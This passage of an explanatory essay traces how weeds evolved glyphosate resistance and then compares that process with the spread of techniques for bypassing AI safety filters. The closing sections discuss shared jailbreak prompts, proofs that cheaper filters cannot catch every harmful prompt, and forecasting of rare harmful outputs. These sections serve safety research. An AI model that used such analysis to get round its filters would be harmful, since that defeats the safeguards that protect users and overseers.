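Finding no resistant *Arabidopsis* plants in the laboratory could not show that weeds would fail to adapt, and farmers already had resistant weeds by the time the results appeared. It only limits how common resistance can be, and farmers spray far more plants than any laboratory can screen. A search for plants that survive because of one strong mutation may also miss weak mutations whose effects could add up over generations. The experiment did not estimate how readily non-target-site resistance might evolve, and Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues call it naive to treat *Arabidopsis* as a model for all weeds. In effect, the experiment tested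 only one way that resistance could evolve, so taking the result as reassurance meant assuming that weeds could not evolve resistance in other ways.

### Changes to the enzyme

Weeds have since evolved more ways to survive glyphosate than to survive any other herbicide. The 2006 review described only two mechanisms, one of them a changed EPSPS in goosegrass.

The amino acid at position 106 of the enzyme EPSPS is normally proline. Resistant weeds have serine, threonine, alanine, leucine or histidine there instead, most often serine. The replacement slightly narrows the pocket that holds both PEP and glyphosate, so the enzyme binds glyphosate less tightly but still works. Researchers first found the serine version in Malaysian goosegrass in 2002 and later in more than a dozen other species. It usually makes a plant only two or three times as resistant, but that can be enough to survive some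 of the doses farmers use.

Some weeds also have a second change, with isoleucine in place of threonine at position 102. Researchers reported this combination in Malaysian goosegrass in 2015, 13 years after the single change. Biotechnologists had already put the same two changes into a commercial glyphosate-resistant maize, along with a genetic switch that makes the plant produce large amounts of the altered enzyme. The weeds evolved both changes but do not have the switch.

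Some smooth pigweed, *Amaranthus hybridus*, has evolved a third change, at position 103. *The Triple Amino Acid Substitution TAP-IVS in the EPSPS Gene* (García, Palma-Bautista and colleagues, 2019) reports that resistant plants from Argentina with all three changes required about 84 times as much glyphosate as susceptible ones for the same effect. Researchers have also found the triple change in Brazil and South Africa, but so far only in this species.

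### Making more of the enzyme

A plant can also survive by making so much normal EPSPS that glyphosate cannot block all of it. Palmer amaranth does this with extra copies of the EPSPS gene, and was the first plant known to have evolved herbicide resistance this way. The first confirmed case of glyphosate resistance in American Palmer amaranth was in Macon County, Georgia, in 2004, according to *Confirmation of herbicide resistance mutations Trp574Leu, ΔG210, and EPSPS gene amplification* (Spaunhorst, Nie and colleagues, 2019). Plants from that population had 100 or more copies of the gene.

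The link between extra copies and survival also appeared in their own greenhouse experiment. They sprayed 100 Palmer amaranth plants, mostly from Indiana fields, with three times the usual dose of glyphosate. All 33 survivors had at least ten copies. The same experiment shows that looking for only one mechanism can be misleading. When they sprayed another 100 plants with chlorimuron-ethyl, an ALS inhibitor, 71 survived, but 37 of the survivors lacked the mutation the researchers were testing for, so those plants must have survived in some other way.

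By 1992, researchers had found that glyphosate could select for extra copies of the EPSPS gene in cultured carrot cells. Bradshaw and colleagues cited that finding, so they knew the mechanism was possible, but they thought it was unlikely to occur in fields. Several other weeds, including waterhemp and kochia, have since evolved extra copies. Some ryegrass plants make more EPSPS without extra copies, by expressing the gene more strongly.

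### Keeping glyphosate away from EPSPS

Glyphosate has to enter a leaf, travel to the growing points and reach the parts of the cell where EPSPS works. Resistant weeds can hinder it at several stages. Some absorb less glyphosate, although this usually gives only weak protection. Others move less of it around the plant. In Argentine johnsongrass, susceptible plants moved 26–29% of the glyphosate to the growing points of their roots and stems, while resistant plants moved 9–11%.

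Much of horseweed's resistance comes from storing glyphosate in the vacuole, a large compartment in plant cells that contains no EPSPS. Within four hours of treatment, resistant horseweed had moved up to 85% of the glyphosate into its vacuoles, compared with 15% in susceptible plants. The pumps that move it are less active in cool weather, so the same weed can be easier to kill then.

Junglerice, a grass weed, has a pump that pushes glyphosate out of its cells. Researchers put the gene for the pump into rice, and the rice removed glyphosate from its cells much faster. Some human tumours resist chemotherapy with a related pump that expels the drug.

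Some resistant giant ragweed survives by quickly shedding the leaves that glyphosate has reached. Older sprayed leaves die within six hours and fall off within a day, before much of the herbicide can spread to the rest of the plant. The plant then regrows from buds that the spray missed. Researchers did not expect this reaction because glyphosate normally acts slowly.

Most plants can break a little glyphosate down into less harmful substances, but few weeds resist it this way. The first well-documented case was again in junglerice, which makes more of certain enzymes that can break glyphosate down. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues suggest that these enzymes may have other essential functions, so changing them could harm the plant. The forecasters were largely right about breakdown, but weeds had many other ways to survive.

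### Resistance can build up in steps

Monsanto's calculation treated several mutations as if they had to appear together, which greatly lengthens the expected wait for resistance. Suppose that a particular change to EPSPS arises in 1 of every 100 million new plants, that different changes arise independently, and that each hectare has a million weeds. Over the 477 million hectares on which farmers used glyphosate in 2018, two particular changes would arise together in one plant about once every 21 years, and three about once every 2 billion years.

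If each change helps the plant survive, however, selection can make the first one common before the second appears. Once plants with the first change fill 100 hectares, about one new plant a year will also gain the second. Once plants with both fill a similar area, about one a year will gain the third. These mutation rates are only illustrative, and many useful mutants will die by chance, but gaining the changes one at a time can cut the time needed from billions of years to decades.

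Weed scientists call this build-up creeping resistance. The measurements for smooth pigweed show how it can happen. Researchers made different versions of the plant's EPSPS and tested them under the same conditions:

| Version of EPSPS | Glyphosate needed to halve activity (micromolar) | Maximum speed | Catalytic efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 3.8 | 91 | 38 |
| One change (position 106) | 97 | 62 | 73 |
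| Two changes (102 and 106) | 3,500 | 9 | 4 |
| Three changes (102, 103 and 106) | 6,500 | 5.7 | 11 |

Maximum speed is how many micromoles of phosphate a milligram of enzyme releases each minute. Catalytic efficiency measures how well the enzyme works when the substance it acts on is scarce.

The first change makes EPSPS about 25 times as hard for glyphosate to block, and all three together make it about 1,700 times as hard. Each change also slows the enzyme, and with all three its maximum speed is 6% of normal. The enzyme's efficiency nearly doubles with the first change, drops to about a tenth of normal with the second and partly recovers with the third, although Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues say that efficiency generally falls as resistance increases.

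The order of the changes therefore matters. Changing position 106 first gives useful protection and leaves the enzyme working reasonably well. Changing position 102 alone makes EPSPS much worse at holding PEP, so researchers expected that change to appear only after one at position 106. They have usually found this order, although coatbuttons, a weed in the daisy family, has a change at position 102 alone.

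Goosegrass shows why selection can favour a second change. *Contrasting plant ecological benefits endowed by naturally occurring EPSPS resistance mutations* tested resistant goosegrass at the recommended glyphosate dose. Plants with only the change at position 106 were less likely to survive than plants with both changes, and those that did survive grew less and produced fewer seeds. Spraying a field of weakly resistant goosegrass can therefore look like a partial success to the farmer while still favouring any plant with stronger resistance.

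Imperfect spraying helps the first weakly resistant plants survive. Some plants receive less than the full dose because others shield them or the spray falls unevenly, and larger plants take more glyphosate to kill. Young rosettes of hairy fleabane, a relative of horseweed, are six times as susceptible to glyphosate as flowering plants. Farmers who spray late can therefore apply the recommended amount and still underdose the weeds.

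Different mechanisms can also combine. Researchers used breeding to separate a target-site trait from a non-target-site trait in one resistant horseweed. One trait alone made plants seven times as resistant as susceptible horseweed, the other nine times, and both together 45 times. In species that cross-pollinate, a plant can inherit one mechanism from each parent, so a single lineage does not have to evolve both.

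### What resistance costs a weed

The forecasters also expected resistant weeds to compete poorly. Resistance makes some weeds less fit, but *Fitness of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* concludes that the effect depends on the mutation, the plant's other genes and the environment. Without glyphosate, for example, goosegrass with serine at position 106 grows as well as susceptible goosegrass.

The double change is more harmful, but only in goosegrass plants with two copies of it, one from each parent. Without glyphosate, these plants grow poorly and produce few seeds, while plants with one copy do about as well as normal ones. Under glyphosate, plants with one copy survive about as often as plants with two and produce more seeds. This kind of harm would do little to stop a rare mutation from spreading in a cross-pollinating weed, where few plants have two copies. It matters sooner in goosegrass,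 which mostly fertilises itself.

Whether researchers detect a fitness penalty from resistance also depends on how they test for it. Without glyphosate, smooth pigweed with the triple change grew normally on its own despite its slow EPSPS, but it produced fewer flower clusters when it competed with susceptible plants. A greenhouse test with one plant per pot would have missed this difference.

Extra copies of the EPSPS gene caused no visible harm to Palmer amaranth in the field, but they reduced seed production in perennial ryegrass, and waterhemp with extra copies weighed less and competed less well with other waterhemp. These disadvantages could make resistance less common after farmers stop using glyphosate, but they do much less to slow its spread while spraying continues.

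### What the forecasters got right

Resistance to glyphosate evolved slowly compared with resistance to several other herbicides. Researchers found the first case 22 years after glyphosate's launch, and Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues describe its rate of resistance as low to moderate relative to the area treated. By that measure, ALS inhibitors, ACCase inhibitors and a group of herbicides that block photosynthesis all produced resistance more readily.

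A forecast of slow adaptation would therefore have been reasonable. The forecasters went further because they gave too much weight to the lack of known cases and to the difficulty of changing one enzyme in one step. The heavy use of glyphosate that followed, which Gaines (2019) calls an "unprecedented selection experiment", tested many more plants and mechanisms than any laboratory had. In 2006, when only two resistance mechanisms were known, *Evolved glyphosate resistance in plants* correctly predicted that researchers would find others and that continued reliance on glyphosate would inevitably produce more resistant weeds.

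## Was the cause the use of one herbicide or the amount of spraying?

After 1996, farmers in the Americas planted engineered crops, sprayed more glyphosate on them, and used fewer other herbicides. Resistant weeds followed, but the timing alone can't show which change was responsible. Weeds may adapt faster when they are sprayed more often, or when they are exposed to only one herbicide, however much farmers spray. The engineered crops may also have been the cause, in which case resistance should be rare where nobody grows them. The answer matters for AI filters because a company can add a second kind of filter much more easily than it can stop screening conversations.

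### More glyphosate and less of everything else

An area-treatment is one herbicide applied once to the whole area of a crop. According to US Department of Agriculture surveys, American soybean received 3.03 area-treatments in 1994 and 1.78 in 2005, when 76% of them were glyphosate. Total spraying had fallen by about two-fifths, so it cannot explain the resistant weeds in soybean. Greater exposure to glyphosate and the reduced variety of herbicides were closely linked, and either could explain the resistance.

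A common measure of variety is the effective number of modes of action,

*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of treatments that use a given mode of action and the sum runs over all of them. Four modes of action in equal use give a *D* of 4. If one accounts for 76% of treatments and three others for 8% each, *D* is only 2.3.

In soybean, *D* fell quickly between 1999 and 2006. In maize it rose until 2005, when it reached 6.8, because farmers added glyphosate to the herbicides they already used. The two crops don't make a useful comparison, though, because many American farmers alternate them in the same fields, so the same weeds face both spraying programmes.

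Soybean farmers later brought other herbicides back, probably because resistant weeds left them little choice. By 2015 they were making 3.23 area-treatments, and glyphosate's share had dropped to 43%. The amount of glyphosate hardly changed, so herbicide variety increased without reducing weeds' exposure to glyphosate. Resistant weeds were already widespread by then, so this change doesn't show how much variety matters. Researchers have to compare individual fields to separate the effect of using one herbicide from the effect of the amount sprayed.

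### Mixing and rotation in Illinois

Evans, Tranel and colleagues (2016), in *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance*, made such a comparison for waterhemp on 105 grain farms in central Illinois. They had more than 500 site-years of spraying records, a site-year being one year's record for one field. Hager, a co-author, describes the method and main results in *Slowing the Evolution of Weed Resistance to Herbicides* (2015). The team tested 66 variables covering soil, landscape, weeds and management, using a classification tree, which repeatedly splits the fields into groups to find the variables that best separate fields with resistant waterhemp from fields without it.

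Management practices predicted resistance better than any other factor. Resistant waterhemp was most common where farmers had used glyphosate in more than 75% of seasons, used few modes of action each year, and rotated herbicides annually. Mixing herbicides was associated with much less resistance. Fields that averaged 2.5 modes of action per spraying were 83 times less likely to select for resistant waterhemp within four to six years than fields that averaged 1.5.

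These results support both explanations, since frequent glyphosate use and a lack of variety were each associated with more resistance. But variety helped when farmers used several herbicides in the same spraying, while rotating herbicides from year to year was associated with more resistance. Hager concludes that rotation increased resistance. The records can't establish that, because some farmers may have switched herbicides after noticing that weeds were surviving glyphosate.

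The direction of the effect is more reliable than the figure of 83. If 83 is a ratio of probabilities, the risk of resistance in fields with more mixing was at most 1 in 83, and the study had only 105 farms. One or two more cases in those fields could have changed the ratio greatly. Farmers who mix herbicides may also be more careful in ways that nobody recorded.

A second herbicide also has to work on the weed in question. Patrick Tranel, another co-author, gives the example in Farm Progress' *Always hit weeds with multiple actions* of a product that combines glyphosate with one other herbicide. The label lists two modes of action, but only one is effective against waterhemp that already resists glyphosate.

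Being close to infested fields was not an important predictor of resistance. Hager finds this encouraging because it suggests that farmers can keep resistance out even if their neighbours don't. The finding seems to conflict with the genetic evidence that waterhemp seed carried resistance into Ontario. But if resistant plants arise in many places, or if seed has already spread through a district, distance to the nearest infested field would be a poor predictor of a farm's risk.

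Evans and colleagues expected mixing herbicides to delay resistance but not prevent it. Illinois Extension's *Tank-mixing herbicides may not be enough to avoid herbicide resistance* reports that recommendations changed almost overnight in response to the study's main result. Eight years later, one of the study's authors reminded farmers that mixing only delays resistance. Hager (2023), in *Recommendations to Manage Herbicide-Resistant Weeds*, adds that the Illinois result concerned target-site resistance. He knew of no similar data on waterhemp that survives by breaking herbicides down.

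### Black-grass in England

Evidence from England points towards the amount of spraying. In *The factors driving evolved herbicide resistance at a national scale* (2018), Hicks, Comont and colleagues surveyed 138 wheat fields on 71 farms for the weed black-grass. They grew seedlings from the fields and sprayed them with three herbicides, two ACCase inhibitors and one ALS inhibitor. In 79% of the populations, each herbicide killed fewer than 80% of the plants.

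Farmers supplied up to ten years of spraying history for 96 of the fields. The researchers defined intensity as the number of days per year on which a farmer sprayed any herbicide, and diversity as the number of modes of action used per year. Resistance was higher in fields with greater intensity. Greater diversity did not reduce it, and neither did ploughing or a more varied choice of crops.

Spraying intensity and herbicide diversity were hard to separate, because farmers who sprayed on more days also used more modes of action. The correlation between the two was 0.87 for 2004–2009 and 0.83 for 2010–2014. Each predicted resistance when tested alone, but intensity always predicted it better when both were in the same model. With correlations this high, that comparison depends heavily on the few farms where intensity and diversity did not rise together.

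Hicks and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that farmers sprayed more because their weeds were already resistant. The link between spraying intensity and resistance held in both the earlier and later periods. It also held for resistance to Atlantis, the ALS inhibitor, which British farmers could not buy before 2005. And farmers with denser black-grass did not use more herbicide. These findings make that explanation less likely, though resistance to older products had probably begun to influence farmers before the records start.

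Even if intensity was a cause, it left most of the variation in survival unexplained. In the model for 2004–2009, intensity, weed density, soil type and the herbicide tested together accounted for 28% of the variation.

The English and Illinois results conflict less than they appear to. Evans and colleagues counted modes of action per spraying, so they could distinguish mixing herbicides from rotating them. Hicks and colleagues counted them per year, so a farmer who mixed two herbicides in one spraying got the same diversity score as one who used them months apart. Resistance was also already common in English black-grass, so many of the herbicides in a mixture may have had little effect. Hicks and colleagues conclude that using several modes of action may fail against resistance that has already evolved.

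### Specialist and generalist resistance

Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, found another reason why variety might appear useless. They studied 132 black-grass populations from the same survey, this time measuring how the plants resisted. They checked 2,574 plants for known target-site mutations, a specialist form of resistance that protects against one mode of action. They also measured AmGSTF1, a protein that marks faster herbicide breakdown. Faster breakdown is a generalist form of resistance because it can protect a plant from several modes of action at once.

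Fields where herbicides had been mixed more had fewer target-site mutations but more of the protein. For cycloxydim, one of the ACCase inhibitors, target-site mutations could account for nearly all the resistance, and plants from fields with more mixing were less resistant. Resistance to the other two herbicides came from both mechanisms, and mixing made no overall difference. The earlier analysis may therefore have shown no benefit from diversity because two opposite effects offset each other.

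Comont and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not prove cause and effect. The protein's link to mixing was fairly weak (*p* = 0.04), although its link to overall diversity was stronger. They cite experiments on other organisms that support their interpretation. In one, bacteria exposed to two antibiotics together evolved broad resistance, while those exposed to a single drug evolved narrow resistance. In another, insecticide mixtures failed to control cockroaches and quickly produced generalist resistance.

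Glyphosate is partly an exception. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues report that the enzymes that break down most herbicides generally do not act on glyphosate. Generalist resistance from these enzymes would therefore more often protect weeds from the herbicides that farmers mix with glyphosate, leaving glyphosate as the only one in the mix that still kills them.

Waterhemp can evolve generalist resistance too. *Target‐site and non‐target‐site mechanisms confer multiple herbicide resistance in waterhemp* describes plants from a Wisconsin field that resisted both atrazine and 2,4-D. There was no record of atrazine use in the field or of its waterhemp being exposed to 2,4-D. The researchers suspect that other herbicides had selected for plants that break herbicides down faster. They also linked one of the enzyme families involved to the same plants' glyphosate resistance, so glyphosate is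 not a complete exception.

### When rotation and mixtures help

The odds formula from earlier shows why rotation may achieve little. If glyphosate kills 95% of susceptible weeds and resistance has no fitness cost, each spraying multiplies the odds of resistance by 20. Suppose the farmer replaces glyphosate every second year with a herbicide that kills glyphosate-resistant and susceptible weeds equally well. The odds stay the same in those years. Resistant plants take about 11 years to reach half the population instead of 5.6, but after the same number of glyphosate sprayings. The delay comes entirely from using half as much glyphosate, not from the variety of herbicides.

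Rotation does more if resistant plants leave less seed, because they then lose ground in the years without glyphosate. Tranel, in the Farm Progress article, says that rotation works only under this condition and that glyphosate resistance carries little or no such penalty. With a fitness cost of *c*, the odds change over each two-year cycle by a factor of

20 × (1 − *c*)²

Resistance would stop spreading only if its fitness cost were more than 78%. A fitness cost of 30%, which researchers have measured for one kind of resistance in johnsongrass, would only slow the spread. If farmers used glyphosate one year in ten, a fitness cost of about 26% would be enough to stop it.

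Mixtures work differently, by killing resistant plants while they are few enough to disappear altogether, so they help much less once resistant plants are common. In the earlier example, 100 hectares had a 99% chance of containing at least one glyphosate-resistant plant, which would survive if the farmer sprayed only glyphosate. If the farmer adds a second herbicide that kills 95% of such plants, the chance that any survive falls to 22%. But the mixture does not reduce the advantage of being resistant. It leaves alive 5% of the glyphosate-resistant plants and 0.25% of the susceptible ones, so resistant plants are still 20 times as likely to survive.

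A weed could still survive the mixture by resisting both herbicides. *From knowledge to action*, a review of resistance mechanisms, explains why this should be rare. If 1 plant in 100,000 resists each herbicide and the two traits arise independently, only 1 in 10 billion resists both. This calculation fails if a single trait protects against both herbicides, and it would fail for layered AI classifiers if a single technique evaded every layer.

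The johnsongrass model in *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* tests these strategies with chance, stored seed and underground stems included. The researchers simulated 30 years of spraying 100,000 times for each strategy, using an ACCase inhibitor and an ALS inhibitor of equal strength:

| Strategy | Resistance to at least one herbicide | Resistance to both |
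|---|---:|---:|
| One herbicide throughout | 29.3% | 16.7% |
| Changing herbicide every year | about 29% | 24% |
| Changing herbicide every ten years | about 29% | 19.4% |
| Both herbicides together | 0.02% | none |

Rotation did not reduce the chance of resistance, and frequent changes made double resistance more likely. The first resistant plants established after about 23 years on average, however often the farmer switched herbicides. Rotation's one benefit was smaller resistant populations, which averaged 124–174 plants per square metre after 50 years, compared with 203 under a single herbicide.

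The mixture did so well partly because it nearly wiped out the weeds before resistance could arise. The model also assumes that resistance affects only one herbicide at a time, so it leaves out the generalist resistance that Comont and colleagues found. Its figures show how well a mixture can work under favourable conditions and are not a forecast for English black-grass or Illinois waterhemp.

Neve, Norsworthy and colleagues (2011) simulated how Palmer amaranth evolves resistance to glyphosate in glyphosate-resistant cotton in the southern United States. Their most effective strategy kept four glyphosate applications but added several other herbicides, some before planting and some mixed with glyphosate. With this strategy, resistance evolved in only 12% of populations. Alternating the cotton with maize, or with cotton that tolerates a different herbicide, roughly halved the risk and delayed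 resistance by two or three years. In this model, farmers could reduce the risk either by adding other herbicides or by using less glyphosate.

Most other theory also favours mixtures. *Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories* cites a review of 16 theoretical papers on resistance. Mixtures did better than rotation in 14 of them and worse in one, and the other was undecided. It adds that most researchers who work with real pests remain sceptical, perhaps because they distrust the models' simple assumptions.

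An experiment with single-celled algae suggests that the choice of herbicides matters as much as whether they are rotated. In *Herbicide cycling has diverse effects on evolution of resistance in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, every population exposed continuously to glyphosate became resistant to it. When glyphosate was alternated with atrazine, every population became resistant to both, but when it was alternated with carbetamide, none became resistant to either. Rotation can therefore work, but farmers may have no way to know beforehand which pairs of herbicides it will work with.

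### Resistance without engineered crops

Weeds can evolve resistance without glyphosate-resistant crops, as ryegrass did in Australia. According to *Interpopulation variability and adaptive potential for reduced glyphosate sensitivity in Alopecurus myosuroides*, early cases came from orchards, where growers relied on glyphosate all season, or from fields where farmers sprayed it before sowing. Orchard growers could already use glyphosate around a living crop, and engineered seed later let soybean and cotton farmers do the same over a far larger area.

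Spain has many glyphosate-resistant weeds and no glyphosate-resistant crops. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues also break down 557 records of resistance worldwide by setting. Nearly a third come from orchards, vineyards and other perennial crops (98), wheat (40), and places such as roadsides and railways (41). Soybean, maize and cotton account for 53%, although not all of those fields grew engineered seed.

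England offers a more direct test of exposure to glyphosate, because its farmers do not grow glyphosate-resistant crops but have used much more of the herbicide since 1990. In *Evolutionary epidemiology predicts the emergence of glyphosate resistance*, Comont, Hicks and colleagues (2019) sprayed seedlings from the same 132 black-grass populations with several doses of glyphosate. The dose that killed half the plants ranged from 230 to 470 grams per hectare across populations. The recommended dose, 540 grams, killed 95.4% of plants on average, so the researchers did not classify any population as resistant.

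Black-grass populations from fields with more past glyphosate use needed a higher dose of glyphosate to control them. Glyphosate used while black-grass was growing predicted lower sensitivity, but glyphosate used to dry out crops before harvest did not. Sensitivity was also lower where more of the black-grass had emerged by the time of spraying. The use of other herbicides did not predict sensitivity to glyphosate. We would expect this pattern if glyphosate selects for resistance by killing the plants it reaches.

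To test whether plants could pass the trait on, the researchers also let survivors from five populations breed, and found that it took more glyphosate to kill the offspring. This makes reverse causation a less likely explanation than in the study of other herbicides, especially as glyphosate was still controlling these weeds well. Farmers had no obvious reason to spray more in response to resistance they could not yet see.

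### Were engineered crops worse than the alternatives?

Engineered crops could still have made herbicide resistance worse overall, depending on what farmers would have sprayed instead. Between 1990 and 2015, American farmers applied glyphosate about 3 billion times to maize, cotton, soybean, rice and two kinds of wheat, counting each hectare treated as one application. By 2015, 17 weed species in the country had evolved resistance to it. Farmers applied ALS inhibitors and one group of photosynthesis blockers about 3.2 billion times in total, and 51 species were resistant to the first and 27 to the second.

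That is about 6 resistant species per billion applications for glyphosate and 24 for the other two groups combined, counting a species twice if it resists both. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older herbicides, because some of their resistant weeds evolved before 1990 and the count of applications leaves out all spraying before then. Even so, it agrees with the wider finding that glyphosate has a low to moderate rate of resistance relative to the area treated.

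In soybean and cotton, glyphosate partly replaced herbicides to which weeds evolve resistance more readily. This may have offset some of the harm from using fewer kinds of herbicide. In the United States, the number of species resistant to any herbicide grew by around six a year in the 1990s and around four a year after the early 2000s. The number resistant to glyphosate grew by a steady 0.9 a year.

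These figures are evidence against the claim that engineered crops sped up herbicide resistance in general, but they do not show that the crops prevented it. The species most able to adapt may already have done so, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the engineered crops. Species counts also do not measure how much land the weeds cover.

### Bias in the resistance records

The international database makes the link between engineered crops and resistance look stronger than it is in some countries and weaker in others. The United States has the most recorded cases and grows engineered crops over a very large area. But the database records American, Canadian and Australian cases by state or province, while it treats Brazil, Argentina, China, India and Russia each as a single place. A weed that becomes resistant across ten American states can therefore count as ten cases,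 while the same spread within Brazil may count as one.

Differences in research effort also distort the comparison. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues attribute Spain's long list partly to extensive work by the University of Córdoba. In Mexico, seven of the nine cases come from citrus orchards, and a single research group documented them. Brazil usually reports only the first case of each kind, so its resistant sourgrass has few entries even though it is widespread.

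Counting by state exaggerates the link between resistance and engineered crops in the United States, while sparse reporting understates it in Brazil and Argentina, which also grow these crops on a huge scale. The records are good evidence that resistance can occur without engineered crops, because a few well-documented cases are enough to establish that, but they can't reliably show how much more resistance the crops caused.

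### How much each factor explains

Exposure to glyphosate is the best-supported cause, though no study has measured how much each cause contributed. Resistant weeds appeared in orchards and wheat as well as in engineered crops, and the English work links past glyphosate use to inherited differences in sensitivity. Exposure does not explain everything, since fields with similar glyphosate use can have very different weeds and be treated very differently after spraying.

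Relying on one herbicide probably made resistance come sooner, though how much sooner is uncertain. The Illinois study and the simulations suggest a large benefit from mixing effective herbicides before resistance is common. The English results suggest little or no overall benefit once resistance is common, or when one trait can make weeds resistant to several herbicides. The evidence for rotating herbicides is weaker, and much of the apparent benefit may come from spraying less of each one.

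Engineered crops explain much of the scale of resistance in American soybean and cotton, because they let farmers spray more glyphosate and drop other herbicides at the same time. But growers in Australia and Spain came to rely heavily on glyphosate without engineered crops.

Researchers have tested the effect of many farms using the same herbicide much less directly than the effect of one farm using it repeatedly. Seed and pollen move between farms, which is a reason to expect widespread use to matter, but in Illinois a farmer's own practices predicted resistance far better than nearby infestations did. The field evidence therefore supports a warning about relying on one defence repeatedly more strongly than one about everyone choosing the same defence.

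## Does the same selection act on attempts to bypass an AI filter?

Natural selection requires that the members of a population vary, that their copies inherit the differences, and that those differences affect how well they survive or spread. Weeds meet these conditions through genes and seed, but a population does not have to be alive to meet them.

With an AI filter, the techniques for bypassing it evolve, not the users. People send a model many versions of a request, share the ones that work, and abandon the ones that fail. The population is the set of techniques in circulation, and a technique's offspring are the copies and edited versions that other people use.

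### Where the variety comes from

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on forums, chat servers and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were bypasses, posted by 803 accounts. They grouped the bypasses into 131 families by similarity of wording. The collection shows how people produce bypasses and pass them on, but it can't show how well current filters work, because models have changed so much since then.

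Most contributors were amateurs, and about 79% of the accounts posted a bypass only once. However, 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine bypasses each. The most prolific account refined and posted 36 bypasses over 250 days. At least some of these people were improving their techniques on purpose, whereas mutations in weeds arise whether or not they help the plant.

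Theoretical work suggests that a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot, in general, recognise every harmful prompt, so some working bypasses would remain for people to find. The large variety of bypasses in 2023 does not by itself prove that the supply is endless.

### Why a cheap filter can't catch everything

Companies usually make the filter smaller than the model, because a large filter would slow every conversation and cost too much. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and notes that leading models are significantly larger. A filter as capable as the model would also raise the question of how to make the filter safe.

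Ball and colleagues prove that training cannot always make up for this difference in computing power. For some models, someone can easily generate harmful prompts that no input filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The filter must also let ordinary harmless prompts through to be useful, so it can't just block everything.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working at once. The model can do that much computation and the filter can't, so the model can uncover a harmful request that the filter can't detect.

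No one has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, though cryptographers have proposed several designs. The oldest relies on a calculation with the product of two large prime numbers, as used in RSA encryption, and assumes that nobody can speed it up by splitting the work. A newer design relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To make the puzzles look random, the theorem also requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

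AI research has recently made some of these assumptions less certain. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect RSA-based puzzles. A group of outside cryptographers assessed a separate set of findings in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Those findings include a quantum attack on some structured lattices, which still requires far too many resources to be practical, and results that strengthen the foundations for unstructured lattices. The theorem needs only one kind of puzzle to be secure. If every kind failed, this proof would fail too, but filters would not become better at catching harmful prompts.

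A more serious limitation is that the theorem proves only that such models exist, not that any particular chatbot is one of them. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have led to real attacks, but the example they cite, the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from users of the blockchain platform Ethereum, doesn't show how often this happens.

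Their other reply is that an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing inside the models needs it to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that it fails. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on outside filters alone, but a weaker one against a company that builds a filter for its own model and can look inside that model.

"Significantly faster" also has a technical meaning. If the model runs for *t* steps, the proof typically covers filters limited to about *t*^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε is one half, a model that runs for a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to a million. The theorem might not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power.

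Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that check the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The limit applies when the harm in an answer is hard to judge, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is easy to build when a harmful answer is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a known poison are probably closer to this easy case.

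*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) reaches a broader conclusion by adapting Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presents the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The proof seems to establish less. The true statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter could fail to prove that statement and still block the prompt. The conclusion may well be right in practice, but Ball and colleagues offer better support for a narrower version of it.

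Neither result shows how common bypasses are or how hard they are to find in a real system. With glyphosate, too, the existence of resistant plants mattered less than how many there were and how many plants farmers sprayed.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose that each attempt to get past a filter succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

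1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This is the same formula that gave the chance of finding a resistant plant in a field. With *p* at one in a million, it gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the companies knows *p* for a current filter. With numbers like these, a developer could try 10,000 attacks before launch, see no failures and still expect one after release. If the same million attempts were split evenly among ten unrelated filters, the chance of at least one success would still be 63%, but each filter would have only a 9.5% chance of failing.

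Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version of the formula, in which each query *i* has its own probability of success:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

When each prompt has a small chance of working, the total risk depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances. One prompt that works once in a thousand tries adds as much risk as a thousand prompts that each work once in a million. Much of the danger therefore comes from a few unusually effective prompts, which a small test is likely to miss.

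The researchers tested whether developers could predict how likely the worst prompts were to succeed without finding them. They had a model write many requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely each was to get a harmful answer. The highest probability in a sample rose predictably as the sample grew. Their forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin, but a test that only counted harmful answers might have found none.

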